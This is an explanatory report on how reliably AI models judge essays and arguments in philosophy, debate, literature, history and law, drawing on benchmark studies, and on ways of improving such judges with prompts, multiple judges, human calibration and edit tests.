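Cooper and colleagues' main measure is whether a judge puts critiques of the same position in the right order. If the expert's overall ratings of two critiques are *r*₁ and *r*₂, and *r*₁ is higher, the judge's penalty is:

- 0 if it also rates the first critique higher
- (*r*₁ − *r*₂) ÷ 2 if it rates them equally
- *r*₁ − *r*₂ if it rates the second critique higher

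The measure averages the penalties for each position and then across positions. Reversing two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of only 0.02, while preferring the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument to the good one adds a penalty of 1, based on Cooper's ratings. But a judge that gave the bad critique 0.9 and the good one 0.95 would receive no penalty, so the measure can miss a judge that is much too generous to bad arguments.

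In the 2025 paper, random ratings had an average error of 0.173, compared with 0.146 for GPT-4o, 0.099 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best of the models. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues suspect that models learn this kind of reasoning mainly from maths and coding, and that it doesn't transfer well to philosophy.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, did better in a small trial reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), a follow-up by the LMCA project. Its error was 0.050 when it reasoned first and 0.065 when it didn't. The trial may have used different critiques from the 2025 test, so we can't compare these figures directly with GPT-5's.

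The project now also reports an LMCA score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, defines it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, the project estimates that even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

In August 2026 the best models were still well below that ceiling. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, 73.6, but LMCA makes up only 60% of the index. The rest comes from a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent and a set of questions on decision theory. Even with perfect scores on both of those, Opus 5 would have needed at least about 56 on LMCA to reach 73.6. Scores on the index had been rising steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the LMCA ceiling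 around August 2027. Models released since August 2026 may already be closer to it.

### Training a judge to reject bad critiques

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested whether expert ratings could also improve a judge. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, to predict the experts' ratings without writing out any reasoning. They did this five times, each time holding back a different part of the dataset for testing.

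On one of the five test sets, they looked at the critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Who wrote the critique | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more before training | Rated 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The trained judge ranked the critiques better than the original model did on all five test sets. Lowering all its ratings could have produced the zeros in the last column, but it wouldn't have improved the ranking. The trained judge closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8. On one test set, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and longer training reduced it to 0.053.

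The original model may have rated worthless critiques so highly, especially those by language models, because it treated fluent, confident writing as a sign of quality. Another possible reason is that the dataset contains unusually deceptive critiques. When Cooper and colleagues chose model-written critiques for LMCA, they favoured ones that their best AI judges disagreed about, and added some that the judges had wrongly rated highly. The researchers consider this a fairly weak influence, because nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular.

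To test the first explanation, researchers had the judge rate reworded versions of the critiques. The ratings barely changed, even before training, so particular words or phrases are unlikely to be the whole cause. But rewording can leave other superficial features in place. The bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument would sound just as plausible in different words, because its appeal comes from resembling a good objection.

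The averages also suggest that authorship explains only a small part of the problem. The original model gave worthless critiques written by people an average of 0.62, even though the expert had given them 0.1 or less. The extra 0.10 for model-written critiques is small compared with that gap.

The trained judge may have learned shortcuts. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, while long ones by the project's own researchers are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well by recognising who wrote a critique. The trained judge kept its advantage over the original model on reworded critiques, so it hadn't simply memorised phrases. But when the critiques were in Mandarin, it did worse than the original on two of the five test sets. Longer training helped on the one set where the researchers tried it.

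### Relying on one main rater

Emery Cooper, one of the dataset's creators, rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 paper and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the 2026 version. A judge's score therefore depends largely on how closely its ratings match hers.

Three colleagues each rated more than 100 of the same critiques, which gives some idea of whether other experts would have rated them similarly. The table shows how far their ratings, and GPT-5's ratings of the same critiques, were from Cooper's first ratings. The measure is an average of the differences on each dimension, with the overall rating usually counting for half.

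| Second expert | Expert's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, so her ratings aren't just personal taste.

In a separate check, four to six experts rated up to 52 critiques independently, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a rating only for a substantive reason, not just because others disagreed. Their first ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the final average, and their final ratings were 0.058 to 0.069 away. GPT-5's ratings were 0.169 away. This comparison favours the experts somewhat, because their own ratings were part of the average.

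The experts most often disagreed about what a text meant or how much detail a refutation needed. As LMCA's approach predicts, in one case they largely agreed on the strength of a critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true.

The raters still disagreed about some critiques after discussion. One position text argues that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while her three colleagues gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. If we had only Cooper's rating, a judge's score of 0.75 would look badly wrong.

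The raters were also a small group who worked on the same project or in related fields. Their agreement shows that experts can share a standard for judging arguments, but philosophers from a different tradition might apply another. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters could have produced different results.

### Debate speeches with fifteen raters each

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with people as judges of 631 opening speeches from debates, such as one in favour of genetic engineering. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side, and a panel of that size reduces the influence of any one person. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems produced the rest.

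Some models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Strong judges mostly ranked the speeches as people did, but gave lower scores. Qwen 2.5 72B and people both gave the human-written speeches about 4 on average, but Qwen gave those written by GPT-2, an old model, only about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 speeches may have flowed better than some others but had weaker arguments and, if so, Qwen gave them low scores despite their fluency.

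The results were very different for a newer model, GPT-4.1. The researchers had it write 152 speeches, and all five judges preferred these to the human debaters' speeches. Style may partly explain this. GPT-4.1's speeches had neat paragraphs, with an introduction, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of people talking. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so we don't know whether people would also have preferred them.

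The score also measures more than sound reasoning, since a good opening speech has to persuade an audience and a rater could fairly give marks for organisation and tone. The debate ratings therefore mix argument with delivery, and LMCA's ratings focus more on argument. But LMCA's ratings depend mostly on one expert, while the debate ratings come from many people.

### Choosing between research proposals

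Judging which research is worth doing also relies on arguments that nobody can fully check in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), published by Anthropic in August 2026, tests this skill for AI safety research by asking models which of two proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them.

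The researchers' first preferences agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a preference, researchers outside the pair then agreed with it 68% of the time. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time.

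The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the preferences, and the worst matched 41%. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the low scores. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also focused too much on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 did better on the other 74 pairs, matching 69% of the preferences.

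The comparison with people isn't quite fair. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter pointed out that only the researchers could revise their scores after talking to a colleague. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. The 77% figure also applies only to pairs of proposals chosen because one was clearly preferred. On the full set of proposals, researchers working alone hardly agreed with each other.

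Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 matched 48% of the preferences at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. However, it was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

AI models do much better at research decisions when they can see the results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate AI agent ran them and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The models could see when an idea was wrong and try another, whereas a judge marking a philosophy essay gets no such feedback.

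## How do judges perform on literature, history and law?

Essays in these fields interpret evidence, such as a line of Shakespeare, an old document or a section of a statute. A student can quote the evidence accurately and still misread it, or reach a sound reading that the marker never thought of.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that quotes Othello's speech beginning "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions about Desdemona. The premise is false, because Othello has no suspicions yet and "wretch" was a term of affection. An essay that accepted the premise could quote the speech and analyse it elegantly and still misread it.

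Some texts support more than one reading. In another question, someone says they have a lot of backstory to explain and gets the reply "Drop the lore man". This could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and a full answer has to give both. DeepSeek R1 gave only one reading and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only the other. Either answer might convince a marker who hadn't noticed the ambiguity.

A standard answer can also penalise a student who takes a different approach. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, explains that German examiners are not allowed to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. Suppose a case asks first whether a contract exists, for 4 points, and then what damages are due, for 6. A student who argues defensibly that there is no contract never reaches the second question. That student can get at most 4 points if the answer is marked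 out of 10, but could get full marks for much less work if it is marked out of 4. The examiner needs a rule for such cases, and Nagl found no study that had tested whether AI graders handle them properly.

### Literature: similar rankings, uncertain marks

LALA has 236 questions about language, logic and literature, each with an ideal answer by the expert who wrote the question. Seventeen models answered them. Six of the experts marked the answers 0, 1 or 2 based on accuracy, relevance and how much of the ideal answer they covered. GPT-5.6 Sol used the same rubric to mark the models' answers to reworded versions of 222 of the questions.

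The experts and Sol ranked the models almost identically, agreeing on which model was better in 132 of the 136 pairs. But a ranking averages marks over hundreds of questions, so random errors mostly cancel out. On individual questions, the correlation between the experts' marks and Sol's was only 0.62, and about a fifth of the marks differed by at least one point on the two-point scale.

Some of those differences may be fair, because the experts and Sol marked different answers. The study therefore can't show how often they would give the same answer the same mark. Each answer also had only one human mark, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed.

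On average, Sol gave 33% of the available marks and the experts gave 40%. The gap was 9 percentage points on literary analysis but about 1 on argumentation. Sol may have held literary answers more strictly to the ideal answer. It gave them 84% of the available marks for relevance but 28% for coverage. The experts were also instructed to look for the points that the question's author considered necessary, so an original reading that left those out could lose marks with both Sol and the experts.

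A second judge, Qwen3 14B, which is much smaller than Sol, marked the same set of answers. Their marks were identical 67% of the time, with a QWK of 0.58. Their disagreement over one joke shows how a judge can reward an invented interpretation. Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, gives Jane a gardener's phone number. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. "Number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. GPT-OSS 120B wrongly claimed that Rob had bought a record and given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener. Qwen gave this answer full marks for explaining a double meaning, while Sol gave it 0.

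Sol was also strict on a question about Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot. The experts gave all 17 answers a score of 0 because none adequately explained what the rewriting did to the speech. Sol gave a 0 to 168 of the 170 answers it marked.

### When a good reading goes beyond the words

Literary critics and historians often infer things that a text doesn't state. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI judge treats such inferences. Five models read interviews with eight maths teachers and, for each of 712 excerpts, wrote one sentence about what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, scored all 3,560 sentences on ready-made measures from Amazon's Bedrock service. People rated 60 of the sentences for accuracy, nuance and clarity.

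The judge's "Coherence" measure came closest to people's overall ranking of the five models, with a correlation of 0.67, but with so few models this could easily be chance. The measure was also useless for telling individual sentences apart, because 59 of the 60 got the top score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sentences often broke off in the middle but still averaged 4.88 out of 5 for coherence.

The judge's scores for "Faithfulness" and "Correctness" should have tracked accuracy better, but they correlated at only 0.21 with human ratings of accuracy, compared with 0.90 for clarity. This again rests on five models, but it is what we would expect if good writing affected the judge's scores for content.

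In the largest disagreements, the judge sometimes scored lower than people and sometimes higher. One interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot." A model wrote that the interviewer was astonished, and people gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5. The judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the interviewer hadn't explicitly said so. When a teacher said, "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay", a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this 5 and people gave it 2.22.

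Han and colleagues picked these examples because the disagreements were very large, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. A judge that marked essays this way would penalise a critic for noticing irony. Some judges made the opposite mistake with proofs, accepting steps that the writer hadn't justified.

### History: thousands of criteria

In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around China's imperial examination, which selected officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote 400 questions and 10,891 criteria for marking the answers, about 27 per question. Most questions are about the examination's history, while 40 ask the model to write an essay as if it were a candidate.

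To choose a judge, the researchers had six models and human experts apply the criteria to 50 answers. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the experts, with an average correlation of 0.77. This figure may be slightly too high because the researchers used the same 50 answers to pick the best of the six models. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how closely two historians would agree with each other.

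BERTScore, a simpler measure of how similar an answer is to a reference answer, barely distinguished Llama 4 Scout (72.7) from Qwen3-235B (72.5). Under the historians' criteria, the two models scored 2.7 and 28.1.

Weak arguments can still score well under these criteria. Each criterion for academic expression is worth 5 points, while each one for evidentiary reasoning, which covers whether conclusions rest on historical evidence, is worth 4. There are also more criteria for expression, so it accounts for about 19% of the total points, excluding the candidate essays, and evidentiary reasoning for about 9%. An answer could fail every criterion for evidentiary reasoning and still get about 91%, as long as it avoided the separate penalties for faults such as invented sources.

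Scored this way, no model met more than 45% of the criteria for academic expression or 38% of those for evidentiary reasoning. In the candidate essays, a serious breach of the rules can outweigh an essay's other merits. The benchmark deducts 60 points for using an emperor's name, which could get a real candidate disqualified.

The historians discarded questions too contested for stable criteria, so the judge's correlation of 0.77 applies to questions where experts could agree on what to look for. This excludes many of the most interesting historical questions. Only 97 of the criteria test whether an answer brings together different scholars' views, and no model met more than 23% of those.

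Historians who could consult reference works averaged only 61% on the benchmark. They may have made mistakes or run out of time, but they may also have chosen different points from those in the rubric. If so, a student's good but unexpected answer could also lose marks.

### Law: polished judgments with bad reasoning

Law is the nearest well-studied case of marking written arguments. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three models took the exam for joining the Polish board that hears appeals about public contracts. Each wrote a judgment on an invented case. The official committee marked the three judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. Each cell gives the marks for GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the smaller Polish model Bielik, in that order:

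| Criterion | Points available | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18 / 10 / 1 | 15 / 18 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions | 30 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 28 / 28 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 / 8 / 4 | 27 / 27 / 25 |
| Logical reasoning | 10 | 7 / 5 / 0 | 10 / 9 / 9 |
| Language and style | 10 | 7 / 7 / 3 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37 / 30 / 8 | 88 / 90 / 85 |

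The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three, while GPT-4o would have passed them comfortably. Language and style count for only 10 points, so the weighting doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4o gave high marks for the law and the facts, but the committee found that Claude had cited articles that don't exist, and that GPT-4.1 had invented a problem that wasn't in the case and filled its reasoning with unrelated rulings.

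The committee members also thought at first that the polished judgments looked legally sound, and they found the faults only when they read more closely. GPT-4o had the correct analysis to compare the judgments with, so a lack of information doesn't explain its marks well.

Three texts are too few to show how often this happens, and GPT-4o is an old model. The committee apparently knew it was marking AI work, which may have made it stricter, but a citation to a non-existent law is an error whoever wrote it.

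### One answer, marked 1, 7 and 8

Expert markers can see the same fault and disagree about how much it matters. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 AI models marked 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam. All the markers had the official grading rules and a reference answer.

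One answer reached the right conclusions in a dispute over a company director's authority. It discussed whether the other party had acted in good faith, but never cited the section of the law that makes good faith decisive. The three examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8 out of 10.

Under the official rules, a correct answer gets 0 or 1 if its reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is "good". The rules don't specify how to score a correct answer that omits the decisive citation. The strict examiner treated the omission as a fatal gap, while the other two thought the discussion had covered the point without naming the section. Examiners face the same problem when they decide which premises a writer may leave unstated.

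Two other answers to that question had the same omission, and the examiners split in the same way. On average, 22 of the 26 models gave the three answers marks close to those of the two lenient examiners. Another three gave marks between those of the lenient and strict examiners. No model consistently matched the strict examiner's marks. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, but it gave the answer described above 5.5.

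The models' agreement with each other could easily be mistaken for accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.36 for the three examiners and 0.77 for the three models studied most closely, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Without the three answers on which the examiners disagreed about the rules, the figures were 0.73 and 0.79, so the models were barely more consistent than the examiners on the rest.

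Averaging the examiners' marks would hide that disagreement. The average of 1, 7 and 8 is 5.3, and the three main models gave that answer 5.5, 5.5 and 6. Compared with the average, the models look almost perfect, even though none of the examiners thought the answer was middling.

Some smaller models had other problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini often noted that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then gave a high mark because the conclusion was right.

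The disputed cases are three answers to one question, and the study had only three examiners, so we can't be sure most Thai examiners would side with the lenient two. The study does show that a school choosing an AI judge for its agreement with the average examiner could unknowingly settle a dispute about what counts as good reasoning.

### How high can agreement go?

Legal markers have long disagreed with one another. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's marks was 0.58, compared with 0.96 for the average of all 17. In a German study, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 exam scripts on an 18-point scale. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.5 points apart.

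These figures limit how well any judge can appear to do. If markers' errors are random, the highest correlation a judge can expect with one marker is roughly the square root of that marker's reliability:

√0.58 ≈ 0.76

A judge that perfectly predicted the professors' average would therefore correlate with a single professor at only about 0.76. Two professors would correlate with each other at about 0.58. A judge that scored 0.65 would agree with a professor more closely than another professor would, but still fall well short of the 0.76 maximum.

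A judge looks even better when compared with an average of several graders. In BenGER, a benchmark of German legal case solutions, a judge's marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human graders. One grader's reliability was 0.63, which gives the average of three a reliability of about 0.84, so a perfect judge would correlate with that average at about 0.91. Comparing 0.76 with 0.63 instead may make the judge seem better than a person. The judge and the graders disagreed most about presentation and about results that students had reached by a different route from the model solution.

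### Do rubrics written by experts help?

Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the specific task is the most effective way to bring AI marks closer to human ones. In *GradeLegal*, a study of German student exams, giving the judge both a sample solution and the examiner's marking scheme raised its agreement with human marks (QWK) from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public law. The public law result comes from only 16 scripts. The marking scheme helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, but the same materials made GPT-5.1's marks less like the human ones.

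Cope and colleagues found a similar benefit on 205 scripts from four American law exams. GPT-5's marks correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80 with a basic prompt and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric. Nagl points out, though, that a judge could correlate perfectly with the examiner while giving every student three points too many.

The Polish judge also had official criteria and the correct analysis, but its marks were far too high. One possible reason is that its criteria were general. For example, it had to check whether the judgment used existing and applicable laws, and work out for itself what that meant in this case. The historians' criteria were specific to each question, so the judge using them only had to decide whether an answer met each one. But the Polish judge was also older and weaker than GPT-5, so we can't tell how much the difference in criteria mattered.

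Rubrics can also miss what makes one answer better than another. In *JudgmentBench*, practising lawyers assessed AI answers deliberately produced at three levels of quality. When the lawyers compared answers in pairs, their verdicts had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, against 0.15 when they used rubrics. GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs than with rubrics, but by less (0.38 against 0.20). Real essays differ in more complicated ways than these answers did, and a pairwise verdict doesn't tell a student what to improve.

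Models agreed with each other more than people did on the Thai answers, and in the OpRaise study of psychology essays they agreed with each other more than with the human markers. But on LALA, Sol and Qwen often disagreed about the same answer, mostly because Qwen was more generous. A second model can therefore catch some errors, especially if it is stronger.

The evidence is strongest for law, where researchers have tested AI judges on real student scripts and measured how much examiners disagree. The LALA and imperial examination studies tested judges only on AI-written answers. Neither shows how a judge would treat a student's original reading of *Othello*, or whether two literary scholars would give it the same mark.

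## How should model judges be used on humanities writing?

Teachers can try to improve a model judge by rewriting the prompt, combining several judges or correcting its marks against a human-marked sample. They can also test it with edited essays. Some of these remedies cost much more than others, and there is little evidence that any of them stops a judge from giving a high mark to an argument with a missing step.

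### Does a more detailed prompt help?

The OpRaise team tried 27 prompts on each of three models before marking its psychology essays. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, June 2026) analyses the results for 153 of those essays. The prompts varied in how much of the rubric they included, what information they gave about the usual spread of marks, and how they instructed the model to reach a mark. The amount of rubric mattered most for Gemini 3 Flash, and the method of reaching a mark mattered most for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best prompt also differed between universities.

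The table shows the typical error, in marks out of 100, for the best and worst combinations of model and prompt. The middle column shows the error from giving every essay the average mark.

| University | Best combination | Average mark for every essay | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 (Gemini) | 7.0 | 10.9 (Claude) |
| B | 9.7 (GPT) | 11.4 | 13.9 (Gemini) |
| C | 6.4 (Gemini) | 7.0 | 10.2 (Claude) |

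A bad combination therefore graded less accurately than a method that ignored the essays. But the best and worst combinations at each university used different models, so the prompt explains only part of the gap. The researchers also chose the best combinations using the same essays they used to measure the error, which makes the best results look better than they would on new essays.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, tests the prompt's effect separately for each model. Changing only the prompt moved Gemini's typical error by up to 3.3 marks, Claude's by up to 1.2 and GPT's by up to 0.7. Including the full rubric made Gemini less accurate and hardly affected the other two. Warning the models not to bunch their marks in the middle did not help any of them.

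RAND, an American research organisation, also found that simple prompts worked well. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of applying expert rubrics, using older models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The simplest put the whole rubric in one prompt. On 235 school essays, its marks differed from the experts' by an average of 12% to 14% of the scale, depending on the model. The average gap was 14% to 18% when the rubric was split into weighted sub-criteria, and 14% to 33% when software searched for a better prompt. Having a model rewrite the rubric first made little difference.

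Three administrative assistants who marked 47 of the essays had an average error of 16%, and Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much. This shows that a cheap judge can match untrained markers, which is a low standard for a university, but not that the judge followed the arguments. Rangel and Davalos used essays from an expanded version of the same collection, where word count alone predicted the human marks quite well.

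A sensible start is one plain prompt with a rubric written for the question, since such rubrics often helped in law. Marking each criterion in a separate call is still worthwhile if students will see those marks, because it reduces the halo effect. The extra calls are also cheap, since marking 1,000 essays once with an open-weight model cost between $0.12 and $7.20 in Rangel and Davalos's study.

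### Why don't several judges cancel out each other's errors?

Suppose three judges each give Version A of the guild essay 6 marks too many because of its polish, and their other errors are −3, 0 and +3. Averaging their marks cancels the other errors, but the average is still 6 marks too high.

Kohli (2026) measured how much judges' errors overlap in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking one step of an argument. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A standard formula converts the overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges:

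effective judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People disagreed about many of the items, but the overlap in the judges' errors was still large on items where at least 80% of people agreed. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result. Its ten judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, and shared errors remained across different developers, prompt styles and training runs.

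Model judges' errors seem to overlap even more on essays. In the three-university study, the errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 between models after allowing for the human mark. By the same formula, three such judges provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The models also agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they were least accurate.

Averaging still has one use, which is to protect a school that doesn't know which model suits its essays from choosing badly. The best model differed between universities, and the average did about as well as the best one at each. The school would have to pay for three models, and it shouldn't treat their agreement as confirmation that they're right.

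### What can a small human-marked sample correct?

If a judge is always too harsh, a teacher can mark some of the essays, measure the average difference between their marks and the judge's, and add it to the judge's other marks. Sunkavalli tested this on the 1,000-point ENEM essays. The judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-marked essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 essays, and most of the error remained even with 100.

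The error that remains after correction still matters when essays are graded against a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After correction with 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

Raising or lowering every score by the same amount also can't change the order of the essays. If a judge gives Version A 81 and Version B 74, taking 10 marks off both leaves Version A ahead.

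In April 2026, Kucia and colleagues calculated how many human-marked essays it takes to detect that a judge is too harsh or too lenient on average. For Llama 3.1 70B, five were enough to show that it marked grammar too harshly. For content, it took between 95 and 340, and in one case 6,508 weren't enough. For organisation, it took between 15 and 525.

When marking content, the judge was too generous to some essays and too harsh on others. These errors mostly cancelled out in the average, so the judge wasn't necessarily better at marking content. A larger sample would measure the average more precisely but wouldn't correct the individual marks. Not every trait beyond grammar was this difficult, since cohesion needed at most 85 essays. The traits didn't include soundness of argument, which could be harder or easier.

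A more complex correction can bring in the human markers' own habits. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to fit a formula that combined the average of three judges' scores with essay length. Its agreement with human marks (QWK) was 0.758, about the same as the agreement between two human markers, but it was 0.621 without length. Much of the formula's accuracy comes from rewarding longer essays. That might be acceptable in a research survey, but students who learned about it could pad their essays.

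Any correction can also go out of date. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average mark for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. Marking 20 essays with both the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five model changes in the study.

### Testing a judge with controlled edits

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) is free software that automates testing a model judge with harmless and harmful edits. The user supplies the judge's instructions, the rubric and some sample texts. One model edits the texts, another checks the edits, and the judge marks the edited texts. The software also reruns the judge on unedited texts for comparison.

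In one trial, DeepSeek V4 Flash marked chatbot answers out of 10. Reordering the criteria in the rubric changed 15.9% of its verdicts, while rerunning it unchanged altered 4.0%. In another trial, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly judged 96% to 97% of answers to maths problems. But in *MAWILE*, it noticed only 41% of the answers damaged by Qwen 3.8 Max's edits and 55% of those damaged by Kimi K3's, so the result depends partly on which model writes the edits.

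Anyone using the software to test a judge on essays would need to change the default settings. One of the built-in "harmless" edits alters how confident an answer sounds, which isn't harmless in an essay. The built-in harmful edits include adding an unsupported claim but not removing a warrant (the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim), though users can write their own edits. Hassell and colleagues also warn that the software measures only how a judge reacts to edits. A judge could react correctly to every edit and still apply the wrong standard.

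### A procedure for marking an argument

A judge that has to set out the argument before marking it has less room to rely on a general impression. The table applies such a procedure to the two guild passages:

| Step | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Write out the premises | The guild had 41 masters before the press came and 9 twenty years later. | The guild shrank from 41 masters to 9. Costerby, with no press until 1510 and about as many plague deaths, went from 38 to 35. |
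| Write out the conclusion | The press was unquestionably the cause. | The press probably caused much of the decline. |
| Name the weakest inference | What came first caused what followed. | The towns differed in no other way that matters. |
| Quote the text that supports it | "First came the press; then came the ruin." | "about the same size, with similar customers" |
| Could a fair reader supply what is missing? | No. Other causes are the point in dispute. | Mostly, because the conclusion is cautious. |
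| Mark the reasoning out of 20 | 8 | 18 |

Only then does the judge mark style, in a separate call. If the school wants one total, it can add a gate for reasoning.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure on essays, and the evidence for its steps varies:

- **Writing out the premises** has only indirect support, from the logic puzzles that a theorem prover checked. Essays have no theorem prover.
- **Naming the weakest inference** is the riskiest step, since judges of maths solutions often picked out the wrong step. A teacher should check this part of the answer first.
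- **Quoting the text** has some support from the experiment in which judges took notes with quotations before comparing summaries.
- **Asking what a fair reader could supply** is only a reasonable idea. It depends on knowing the subject, and the Thai examiners disagreed about a question of this kind.
- **Marking style in a separate call** has the best support, from the tests of the halo effect. Whether it helps to mark reasoning first is untested.

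Every argument has a weakest inference, so the procedure could lead a judge to mark down good essays just because the judge has to name one. RAND's results with elaborate methods are another reason for caution. Before adopting the procedure, a school should compare it with a plain prompt, and the test essays should include some that experts consider sound.

### A check with local essays

With the students' permission, an instructor or benchmark author could apply the four-version design described earlier to real essays that state or defend an important warrant. For each essay, they would polish the style of one copy, replace the warrant in another with a neutral sentence of similar length, and make both changes in a third. A colleague who knows the subject should confirm that the polishing added no reasons and that a doubtful reader would ask for the missing warrant.

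The judge marks every version several times. Human markers who don't know the purpose also mark them, but each sees only one version of any essay. The average changes might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Change to the essay | Judge | Human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the style | +5 | +1 |
| Remove the warrant | −2 | −9 |
| Do both | +3 | −8 |

This judge gives the polished essay a higher mark than the original despite the gap in its argument, while the human markers give it 8 marks less. If the human markers hadn't lowered their marks either, the rubric or their training would need attention before the judge did.

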